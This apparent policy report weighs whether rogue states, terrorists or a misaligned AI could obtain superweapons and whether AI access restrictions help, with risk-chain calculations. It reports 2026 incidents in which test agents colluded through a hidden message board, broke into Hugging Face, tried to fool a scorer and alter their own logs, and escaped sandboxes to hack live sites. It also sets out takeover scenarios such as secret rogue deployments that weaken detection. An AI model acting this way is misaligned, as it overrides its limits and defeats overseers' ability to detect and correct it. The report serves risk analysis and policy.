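### Could a pariah state build weapons of dominance?

No country has built a weapon that can reliably find every submarine or stop every missile, so a rogue state cannot copy one. It would have to invent one, probably with better AI than its rivals have, and chip controls work best against a state that has to train its own frontier model.

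North Korea's economy produces roughly $30 billion a year, according to South Korean estimates. A training run that cost $1 billion would take about 3% of that, and one that cost $10 billion would take a third. Theft can provide some of the money. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. But North Korea would still need tens of thousands of restricted chips, as well as people who could train the model.

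The same hackers might steal a finished model instead. That would save North Korea the cost of training, but its rivals would have the same model, better successors and far more chips to run them on.

Fearon doubts that even the leading powers could use AI to escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. A strike to disarm a nuclear state would have to work perfectly the first time, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or place its weapons at random locations. Even if an AI system designed a brilliant weapon, building and using it would still require factories, training and thousands of small decisions. A poor country would find this especially hard.

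Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of such weapons more seriously, and Fearon admits that some imaginable abilities would defeat his argument, such as an AI's ability to brainwash a country's leaders. But both views imply that a pariah state is unlikely to reach dominance over a great power first.

A rogue state might achieve more against a weaker neighbour. A stolen or open-weight model could help it shut down a small country's power and banking systems. Whether this amounted to dominance would depend on how quickly the country recovered and whether an ally defended it.

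A great power's lead in AI could also frighten a rogue state. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a government may feel forced to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. It might also build more warheads, or turn to a contagious weapon that missile defences could not stop. Chip restrictions would do little to prevent either, since North Korea can already make warheads and, if the State Department is right, biological agents.

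## Would a misaligned AI be stopped by limits on access?

Unlike a terrorist or a pariah government, a misaligned AI doesn't need to get hold of a powerful AI model, because it already is one. Refusing, vetting or banning customers therefore has no effect on it while it runs on its developer's own computers.

Restricting customers' access could not have prevented the best-documented case of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) getting out of control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cyber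 filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. Developers need to know what a model can do without safeguards, so a model may be least restricted inside the company that makes it.

Limits on who can copy or build a powerful model may help more, but how much depends on where the misaligned AI comes from.

### Two ways a misaligned AI could arise

A careful developer could train a misaligned AI by mistake. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, including evading human control, to appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most. A developer may not discover everything its model can do before releasing it. An unintended goal may be even harder to find than an ability, because a model with the right goal and a model that has only learned to score well can behave the same way in a test.

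This problem could grow as companies hand more of their research to AI, because a hidden flaw in one model could affect how it trains and checks the next. The testing organisation METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

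Even if one company makes a safe model, a careless developer could also train a misaligned AI some years later, once costs have fallen enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that as more developers gain dangerous abilities, accidents become more likely and coordination becomes harder. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay about what might happen after researchers learn to control powerful AI, argues that such AI will spread unless somebody acts to stop it. The essay is mainly about owners with bad intentions, but the technology would reach careless owners in the same way.

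The number of developers matters even if all of them are careful. If *n* developers each have an independent chance *q* of producing a dangerous misaligned system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 2%, to take an illustrative figure, the overall chance is 5.9% with three developers and 45.5% with thirty. If the thirty are careless and *q* is 10%, it rises to 95.8%. Real developers copy one another's methods, so their chances are not independent, and a good safety method or a shared flaw would affect many of them at once.

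Restrictions on building AI can't stop a careful developer from making a mistake, but they can keep the number of developers small, so that fewer careless ones build it. Chip controls, secure weights and limits on open release all limit the number of developers to some extent, for as long as they last. The objection that access restrictions are irrelevant to misaligned AI overlooks this effect. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to plan in advance how to stop the spread of models that prove impossible to control.

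### Why would an AI want a weapon?

An AI could have a use for a superweapon even if nobody trained it to like weapons. Imagine a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible for a company over many years. It would probably make more if people couldn't switch it off, retrain it or take away its computers. The same is true of a system whose goal is to prove theorems or win a game, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A superweapon would be an extreme way to reduce interference, since it could disable the people who might interfere or frighten them into standing aside.

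Whether an AI would gain by trying to seize control depends on its alternatives. Let *c* be its chance of achieving its goal if it cooperates with people, and *w* its chance if it tries to overpower them. If it cares only about that goal, it does better by trying to overpower them whenever *w* is greater than *c*. An AI with a 60% chance of achieving its goal peacefully therefore has no reason to attempt a takeover with a 5% chance of success. But if it expects its developer to delete it tomorrow, *c* might be close to zero, and then even a 5% chance would be better than cooperating.

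*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* uses similar reasoning to explain why an AI might act before it is strong enough to be likely to win. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that waits may lose its only opportunity. The essay adds that such an AI may want something much smaller than control of the world, or may overestimate its chances. Early attempts would probably fail and give people some warning, but a failed takeover might still do a lot of damage.

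The argument assumes that the AI has a long-term goal about the outside world, but such goals may never arise. Developers mostly reward a model for finishing the task in front of it, and a system that aims only to finish today's task gains nothing from a weapon that takes a year to build. A reader commenting on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description. In this reader's view, the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped them do so.

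This is a good reason to think weapon-seeking is less likely than a general theory of power-seeking implies. It is less reassuring about the future, because companies want agents that can work on larger projects for longer. An agent running a ten-year project has more reason to remove obstacles than one fixing software.

An AI that does want power may still find a weapon a poor way to get it. Making one involves suppliers, money and time, any of which could expose the plan. Remaining useful and gaining people's trust might work better. A weapons project helps the AI only if it raises *w* in the inequality above by more than the risk of discovery lowers it.

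Weapons of mass killing could also backfire on an AI. Mirror bacteria or an engineered virus could not infect it, but they could kill the people who run its power stations, repair its data centres and make its chips. Until machines can do all this work, an AI that killed most of humanity would probably stop running soon afterwards. An AI with long-term goals should therefore prefer weapons that disable or intimidate. This protection fails if the AI misjudges how much it needs people, or if its goal doesn't require it to survive.

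### Hands, money and laboratories

An AI system can write software without help, but most superweapons are physical objects. The table outlines what an AI would have to obtain from the outside world.

| Weapon | What an AI could do on computers | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon | Almost everything | Enough computers to run on |
| Engineered pathogen | Research and planning | Materials, a laboratory and skilled hands |
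| Nuclear bomb | Calculations and coordination | Fissile material and heavy industry |
| Submarine tracking or missile defence | Design and data analysis | Sensors or interceptors, factories and realistic tests |
| An existing arsenal | Deceive its owners or break into their systems | Owners who let AI systems near the controls |

Money may be the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. An AI could earn it through online work or steal it. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows that hackers can steal large sums remotely.

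An AI with money could hire people to do physical work for it. If it hired novices and coached them by text, it would face the same difficulty as the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where few novices completed the core laboratory tasks even with AI help. Later models may coach better. An AI could also hire trained scientists and lie to them about the purpose of the work, as the Soviet Union did with most of the staff of Biopreparat. But each additional employee or supplier might become suspicious. Good advice can reduce failed attempts, but growing cells and building factories would still take time.

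Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to overcome these limits. Even if they were only as capable as people, they could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and they would have the advantage if they coordinated. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, replies that a single AI would have to be better than the vast majority of people and other AIs to gain control of the world. The commenter thinks this is extremely unlikely because specialists outperform generalists.

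But many copies of a model could specialise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided the work, and Wijk and colleagues think that together they did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a long time. The agents also got in one another's way and sometimes came into conflict. The comment is more persuasive about the agents' opponents, who would include companies and governments with their own AI systems.

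Cyberweapons require the fewest physical resources, and warnings about the near future mostly concern them. Amodei wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). That period has not yet ended. Such an attack would count as a superweapon in this report if it could disable a state.

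Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, worries about a slower process in which AI agents gain power without building a weapon. The agents would first keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. They would weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring newer, more capable models into the group. Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its work to AI, until the agents controlled the development of later systems. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those systems so heavily that the agents could take over existing "hard power".

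Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is a personal impression, and nobody has a way to measure the distance. One reader asked how a takeover would physically happen and doubted that most of the possibilities, from nanotechnology to a robot coup, would be available within six months. For that period, Cotra forecasts only that agents will probably become able to set up a lasting secret group inside a company. The later steps to a takeover depend on people continuing to hand over power without noticing. Governments could block the last step by keeping AI systems away from the controls of their most dangerous weapons.

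### What AI agents did in 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each supposedly isolated from the others. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat, discovered that others were running at the same time, and set up a message board. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

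The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They went to Hugging Face mainly hoping to find clues about how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the required method. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key.

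This behaviour supports part of the argument about instrumental goals. Nobody asked the agents to break into a company or tamper with records, but they did both because they expected it to help them pass. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion of the findings on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

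Some agents even risked failing their own exercises to gain information for the others. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, and an agent may have treated a message from another agent as an instruction. That may be a simpler explanation than loyalty to other AI systems.

The agents broke into a company to pass a test, which is very different from seeking a weapon of mass destruction. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the enormous records. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

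In July, Anthropic also revealed that its models had breached three organisations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaping test environments and reaching outside systems. It also describes an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The rate in ordinary use could be much higher or lower, depending on the tasks and on what the agents can reach.

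In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI agents had also entered the live systems of several Indian organisations "during research and evaluation activity" and read business records, including personal data (Aryan, *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*). The organisations did not notice the intrusions and learned of them from the AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). By then, Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases of its models hacking outside systems in 2026, and OpenAI had apologised for an agent that hacked an Australian government website. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* notes that the Indian cases do not prove that an AI had developed malicious intent.

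Later that month, the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, supposedly from a test that Epoch AI owns. It repeatedly told them never to give up. Nobody told them to hack anything, but they probed Epoch AI's live website, tried to obtain administrators' credentials and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the change and found their way back to the real one. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that Epoch AI could not confirm this.

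People can also easily blame AI for accidents. After outages in November at Microsoft, an American bank, an airline and the US aviation authority, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK.

In all these confirmed incidents, agents exceeded their authority in tests or research. This is good evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task and that their developers may not notice at the time, but it is not evidence that any AI has sought a superweapon.

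### Which limits might hold?

Limits on users can help in some such cases. Trajectory Labs was an outside user that had instructed its agents never to stop, and a vetting scheme might have required it to use a sealed environment. Vetting can reduce the number of careless people who operate powerful agents, but it does nothing about careless testing at the company that does the vetting.

Limits on tools and networks affect the AI directly, because an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot hack a company, hire a chemist or order supplies. One of Cotra's readers asked why OpenAI had not simply run its tests on machines with no outside connection. Its agents had no general access to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied them with software, and they used it to communicate and eventually to get out.

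Agents had already gained administrator access to that server in late June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the server and erased the messages that agents had left there. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within a day new agents had begun to communicate through the replacement. Erasing the old messages did not prevent this, because the new agents could rediscover the same opportunity themselves.

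Stricter separation would probably have prevented this attack, but it would also make agents less useful. Companies want agents to install software, search for information and work with colleagues, and each connection they need for this is a possible way out. Isolation is therefore more practical for dangerous tests than for everyday work.

Securing the weights would make it harder for an AI to escape to outside computers. But an AI that does a company's research could be harder to stop from stealing the weights than an outside hacker, because it already works inside the company's systems. The process that Cotra fears also does not require an escape, at least at first, because the agents would use the company's own chips.

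METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside the companies that developed them, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that these models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that was hard to remove. It expected this to become substantially easier for them within months. Each company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its choices.

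The Hugging Face attack is consistent with this assessment. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Neither step required understanding the agents' goals. But the ability to switch off an AI is of limited use until someone notices that it is misbehaving. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI did not detect the unusual activity and connect it to the attack until 19 July, and some agents had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

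A halt to training more capable models would avoid these problems if it came early enough. *The Problem*, which calls on governments to stop the development of such models, mentions a danger threshold that Anthropic has used, which is a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and indefinitely avoid being shut down. METR's findings suggest that no model could do all of this by March 2026, so a halt then might still have been early enough.

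## Which of the three is the greatest danger?

Rogue states are the most capable of the three actors today. North Korea has nuclear weapons, whereas no terrorist group has come close to a superweapon, and nobody has shown that an AI system has tried to get one. But the danger also depends on how willing an actor is to use a weapon, and a cult may be eager to use one that a government may be afraid to use. AI could also improve some actors' chances of getting a superweapon far more than others'.

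| | Rogue states | Terrorists | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A handful | Many groups and individuals, few of whom want mass death | No known case of one seeking a weapon, but one model can run as thousands of copies |
| Capability | High for known weapons, low for weapons of dominance | Low, apart from rare groups with money and scientists | High on computers, low in physical work |
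| Motive | Survival and coercion | Usually a political cause, rarely mass death for its own sake | Removing obstacles to a long-term goal, if it has one |
| Fear of retaliation | Strong | Weak in a group that has no territory or expects to die | Unclear; it has no cities to bomb, but people can switch it off |
| Exposure to blowback | High from contagious weapons | High for a group with supporters to protect, irrelevant to a doomsday cult | Immune to disease, but needs people to keep its computers running |

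None of the three is the most dangerous by every measure. A doomsday cult has the least reason to hold back, but such cults are rare and usually incompetent. A misaligned AI is the hardest to judge, because the threat of being switched off might either restrain it or push it to act sooner.

The first two rows show a few capable states and many weak terrorists. Whether the terrorists' numbers can make up for their weakness depends on how many things an attacker has to get right.

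### The risk chain model

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) uses a simple model to examine whether a few powerful actors or many weak ones pose the greater biological risk. It treats an attack as a chain of *N* steps, from intention to release, and an actor must complete every step. "Power" means anything that helps an actor complete them, such as money, staff and skill.

The model makes two main assumptions:

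- An actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail and very strong ones nearly always pass, so extra power matters most in the middle.
- Power follows a power law, which means that actors become rarer at a steady rate as power increases. For example, if actors with ten times the power were a hundred times rarer, there might be 10,000 actors with a power of 1, a hundred with a power of 10, and a single one with a power of 100.

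Let *s*(*x*) be the chance that an actor with power *x* passes one step. If the steps are equally hard and independent of one another, its chance of passing all of them is *s*(*x*)ᴺ. The number of actors with that power is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is a positive constant. The expected number of successful attacks by actors with power *x* is therefore proportional to:

*x*⁻ᵃ × *s*(*x*)ᴺ

The first part of this formula favours weak actors because there are more of them, but the second favours strong actors, and more so with each step added to the chain.

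According to *Who Should We Fear More*, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps an attack requires falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit what an actor can achieve.

The model compares possible attackers on the assumption that an attack has happened. It does not show how likely an attack is.

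### A worked example

A simplified version with only two levels of power shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose ten states each have a 0.9 chance of passing any given step, and 10,000 small groups each have a 0.3 chance, which AI help would raise to 0.5. Suppose also that every state and every group tries once. These figures are invented. The table shows the expected number of successes.

| Steps in the chain | Ten states (0.9 per step) | 10,000 groups without AI help (0.3) | 10,000 groups with AI help (0.5) |
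|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 24 | 313 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 78 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.06 | 9.8 |

With ten steps, the states' total is 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, and the groups' total is 10,000 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.06. A successful attack is then almost sixty times as likely to come from the states as from the groups, although there are a thousand times as many groups. With five steps, it is about four times as likely to come from the groups. The states become the more likely source at seven steps, or at 12 if the groups have AI help.

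Restricting AI protects best against attacks that would be difficult anyway. In the ten-step chain, a perfect restriction, which holds the groups at 0.3, lowers their expected successes from 9.8 to 0.06, a cut of more than 99%. A leaky restriction that holds them at 0.4 would still be worth having, since it would leave about one expected success. In the five-step chain, a perfect restriction removes 92% of the groups' expected successes but leaves 24, which is far from safe.

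Restricting access to AI would reduce the danger from states much less. Even without AI, states have 3.5 expected successes in the ten-step chain. If AI raised their chance at each step to 0.95, that total would rise to 6.0, and a restriction they could not evade would bring it back to 3.5, a cut of about 40%. States are also better than small groups at evading restrictions.

AI makes such a large difference to the groups because small gains at each stage of an attack multiply. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) showed this with data from an early OpenAI experiment. OpenAI had asked 100 people to complete five written tasks covering the stages of a biological attack. Half of them could use a chatbot as well as the internet. Walsh treated their accuracy scores as the chances of passing each stage and ran 10,000 simulations.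 For an attack that would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded, expected deaths were 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. An average improvement of only 28% at each of the five stages is enough to produce that 3.4-fold increase.

These figures do little more than illustrate the method. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between its two groups, so the chatbot's apparent advantage may have been due to chance. Writing a good plan is also much easier than carrying one out. Walsh distinguishes the two and warns that a chain model may oversimplify parts of an attack.

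In 2024, Walsh also assumed that AI could make steps easier but could not reliably replace any of them. That assumption is out of date for cyberattacks, where AI agents have already done most of the tactical work in a real campaign. An AI that takes over whole steps leaves the attacker fewer to complete, which in this example helps the groups far more than the states.

### The strongest few groups

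Giving all 10,000 groups the same ability hides how much of the danger could come from a few capable ones. Suppose ten of them resemble Aum Shinrikyo, with money and trained scientists, and have a 0.7 chance of success at each step. In the ten-step chain without AI, those ten together have 0.28 expected successes, almost five times as many as the other 9,990 combined.

This supports the complaint by Hersman and Nelson, whom Mauroni quotes, that AI companies pay too much attention to lone attackers.

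### How many would try?

Most groups would never attempt a mass killing, which greatly lowers their total in the example. If one group in a thousand tries, the groups' total in the ten-step chain is about 0.01, even with AI help. Their total would match that of ten states that all try only if 36% of the groups tried.

Most states would not try either, and some that succeeded would not use the weapon. If the last step is the decision to use it, and fear of retaliation lowers a state's chance of taking that step from 0.9 to 0.05, the states' total falls from 3.5 to 0.19. The groups would then match that total if only 2% of them tried. A different assumption about motive can therefore reverse the ranking, even if the actors' capabilities stay the same.

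Righetti has tried to estimate realistic numbers for a similar chain for lone attackers and very small groups. He estimates that about 89,000 people could now engineer a virus and avoid being stopped, and that AI help with laboratory work and planning would raise this to about 981,000. In his model, very few of them ever try. Each year, about 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology do so, and the rate is lower among everyone else.

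These estimates imply roughly one attempt every 130 years without AI help and one every 19 years with it. Righetti assumes that a fifth of attempts would start an epidemic, and his central estimate is that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. With AI help, the expected toll rises from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave a median increase from 2,000 to 8,000.

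Righetti's model gives people with doctorates the highest rate of attempts of any group, whereas Amodei thinks that people able to make a plague are unusually unlikely to want one. If Amodei is right, the danger without AI is smaller than Righetti thinks, and AI would increase it by a larger factor. There have been too few cases to settle the question.

### One very hard step

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in causing a global catastrophe with a biological agent is so much harder than the others that weak actors hardly matter. He says such an agent has to spread by itself over large areas and be new, so that defenders do not know how to respond.

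But if the agent is new, its maker doesn't know how it will behave either. How well an organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, including the bodies and behaviour of the people it infects, so nobody can calculate its spread from its design. The maker would have to test it under realistic conditions, change it and test it again. Montague thinks this repeated testing would be tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

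He also thinks AI can do little about it, because the problem is a lack of data about the outside world. He compares this to the equation Y = X + 7, which even a superintelligence could not solve without being told one of the values.

Suppose the worked example had a very hard eleventh step, which states pass one time in ten and groups one time in 10,000, and AI didn't help either of them with it. The states' total would be 0.35, and the groups' total would be 0.001 even if AI had helped them with the other ten steps.

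Montague concludes that lone attackers and very small groups lack the resources for such a project, while most governments have easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations large enough to pay for the tests, small enough to avoid notice and malicious enough to want the result. His main example is Aum. He thinks controls on who may use biological tools would achieve little against such an organisation, because anyone who can afford the testing can also afford to get round the controls. He would rather intelligence agencies looked for the large, unusual projects that the testing requires.

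Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attribute most of the danger to weak actors. They reach that conclusion only for short chains. They also find that the hardest step is the main limit on any actor, which his argument requires. Their disagreement with him is about whether biology contains a step as hard as he claims.

Montague bases his estimate of the difficulty on reasoning and acknowledges the lack of data. His argument covers only new agents. He accepts that a known disease such as smallpox would be dangerous if it returned, but thinks existing vaccines and experience would make the outbreak easier to contain. Even so, it could kill enough people to count as a superweapon attack before doctors contained it. The groups may not face Montague's obstacle if they use known pathogens, and restricting AI may still help to keep the other steps difficult.

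### Estimates of each actor's share

Snyder-Beattie ranks the actors differently. He considers only biological catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity, and leaves out AI as an actor. His best guess is that about 80% of the risk comes from non-state attackers (range 65–95%), 15% from states (5–25%) and 5% from accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists (1–10%). He warns readers not to take the numbers literally, since they rest largely on intuition.

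He expects most of the states' share to come from accidental or unauthorised release, so deliberate attacks by governments make up less than 3% of his total. That explains most of the difference from the risk chain model. A state may be the actor most likely to succeed in making a weapon but still add little to the risk if it is very unlikely to use it.

Snyder-Beattie also thinks that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mainly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. The evidence on terrorists' motives is much less clear. His 80% figure depends on that view and on his expectation that future attackers will have substantial help from AI, so it is not evidence that terrorists would succeed without AI. If he is right, restricting the help AI gives poorly resourced attackers would address the largest part of the risk, and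 he names better AI safeguards among his priorities. He and Montague disagree on this, though both want more intelligence work.

It is also easier to say what share of the danger each group poses than how large the total danger is. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extrapolated from past biological and chemical attacks, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern continues, any one attack has a 0.0014% chance of killing more than 5 billion people. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of the attacks on that scale lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million.

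The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100, or about 400 in a million a year spread over eighty years. His figure covers all attackers and a slightly broader range of outcomes, but that hardly accounts for a difference of almost three hundred times. *Exaggerating the Risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* argues that neither Ord nor Millett and Snyder-Beattie adequately support their figures.

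Extrapolating from the past is particularly weak here because it assumes that the same kinds of people will keep trying with the same kinds of tools. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* acknowledges that the deadliest biological attack by a small group killed only five people, but it predicts much worse. As attacks come to require less knowledge, resources and determination, people who would never have tried before may start to. This is a reason to distrust the lowest estimates, though it doesn't show that the highest ones are right.

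### Where a misaligned AI fits

Snyder-Beattie thinks AI systems acting for themselves might come to pose a greater risk than accidents, states and terrorists combined, but he gives no number. If AI accounted for half of the total risk and the other sources kept the same proportions, the terrorists' share would fall from 80% to 40% and the states' from 15% to 7.5%, though neither would be less dangerous.

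The risk chain model is not much help in judging whether he is right, because it describes an actor's power with a single number. A misaligned AI might pass every step that can be done on a computer and fail the first one that needs a laboratory. One very hard physical step would limit the AI just as it would limit anyone else. If Montague is right about testing, even a superintelligent AI could not be confident that a new pathogen it designed would spread.

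AI systems are also hard to count, because the model treats actors as independent, while copies of an AI system share the same training and can exchange what they learn. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were closer to one strong attacker than to 700 weak ones. In the ten-step chain, 700 separate actors with a 0.5 chance at each step have 0.7 expected successes in total, about the same as a single actor whose chance at each step rises to 0.97 because its copies cooperate.

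In the near future, the case for ranking misaligned AI as the greatest danger is strongest for cyberweapons and weak for pathogens, which need laboratory work. Over a longer period, the ranking depends on whether AI systems develop dangerous long-term goals, and there is no historical rate from which to estimate how likely that is.

### One weapon, three motives

The three actors might regard the same weapon differently. One example is mirror bacteria, whose molecular structures would be reversed. These bacteria might escape immune defences and resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria. Nobody has made them, but *AI and Cheap Weapons* suggests that if somebody did, most people might die from infection or the loss of crops.

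A rogue government could sensibly use mirror bacteria only as a threat: if you destroy us, everyone dies. According to the essay, this would appeal most to a government that could not get nuclear weapons or other weapons it could aim. North Korea therefore has less reason to want mirror bacteria than a pariah state without a nuclear bomb. The threat would work only if enemies knew about the weapon and believed the government would release it. Even a government that never meant to carry out the threat would have to store the bacteria safely for as long as it relied on them, and weapons laboratories have a poor record of preventing leaks.

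Deterrence would be useless against a cult that wanted to end the world. The essay also mentions attackers who might release mirror bacteria because they underestimated the consequences, and fear of blowback could not restrain them either. These actors would be the most likely to use the weapon if they had it, but they are the least able to make it.

A misaligned AI could not be infected by a biological weapon, but it would still have a reason not to use one while it depended on people to keep it running.

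Scientists who meant no harm once hoped to create mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie calls this the only project he knows of that could have caused a catastrophe without any malice, and it is one reason he keeps accidents in his estimate. He believes recent efforts have made such scientists much less likely to finish the work. *AI and Cheap Weapons* quotes a 2024 article in *Science* by Adamala and colleagues, who recommend that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria be banned and that funders refuse to support it.

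Adamala and colleagues also want governments to consider controls on some of the technologies involved, so that anyone trying to make mirror bacteria will still face several slow, difficult and expensive steps. This is the strategy from the risk chain model, applied to a single weapon. Threats of retaliation might deter a government from releasing mirror bacteria, but they would not stop a cult or prevent a leak. Keeping the steps hard would hinder all three actors, unless an AI became able to do the difficult research for them. According to the essay, an AI with superhuman skill in biology could probably do that research.

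## Do restrictions weaken the defenders?

Restrictions on AI access that slow attackers can also slow defenders. A vaccine researcher may need to ask an AI model the same questions as a bioterrorist, and a hospital's security team looks for the same software flaws as a hacker. Some critics therefore claim that restrictions do harm, because attackers evade the rules and arm themselves while law-abiding defenders lose access to AI.

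Restrictions can weaken the defenders only by depriving them of useful AI. How useful AI is to them depends largely on whether anyone can repair the weakness a weapon exploits, and how quickly.

### Who gains from published knowledge?

AI researchers argued about this in 2019, when language models were far weaker. That February, OpenAI announced its GPT-2 model but withheld the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Several researchers objected with arguments from computer security, where people who discover a flaw usually publish it after giving the software's maker time to fix it. They said malicious people could easily build such models anyway, and defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

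*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether these arguments work outside computer security. In its framework, publishing knowledge helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have discovered it or learned it from one another, and if they have the skill and resources to apply it. Publication helps defenders if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge, a good fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

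Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A great power's scientists would often discover it anyway, and a lone attacker may not understand it. A pariah state or a group like Aum Shinrikyo is more likely to be in the zone. Ready-made code or weights bring less capable people into it, and an AI model that explains a paper and corrects the reader's mistakes probably brings in more.

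Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasoned like this, everything would be published. They think researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. The same argument applies to a company that releases a dangerous open-weight model because its competitors are about to.

The table applies the framework to four kinds of knowledge that they discuss.

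| Knowledge | Is there a good fix? | How hard is it to spread the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually, within weeks | Often easy, through automatic updates |
| A flaw in master-key locks, published in 2003 | Only replacing the whole system | Hard, because people have to change the locks by hand |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes; there is still no HIV vaccine | Slow, because a vaccine has to reach a whole population |
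| How to enrich uranium | No; a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better shelter | There is nothing to spread |

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness usually improves security for software, but that this doesn't apply to AI research. Attackers find software flaws more easily than they make scientific discoveries, so keeping a flaw secret protects less than keeping a discovery secret. Many misuses of AI also exploit social habits, such as recognising a colleague by his voice, which no software update can change.

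They call this conclusion tentative, and AI has changed since 2020, when the dispute was about papers and models that helped defenders mainly by showing them what to expect. Current models can also find flaws and help write the repairs, so a defender without access now loses a tool as well as information.

### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

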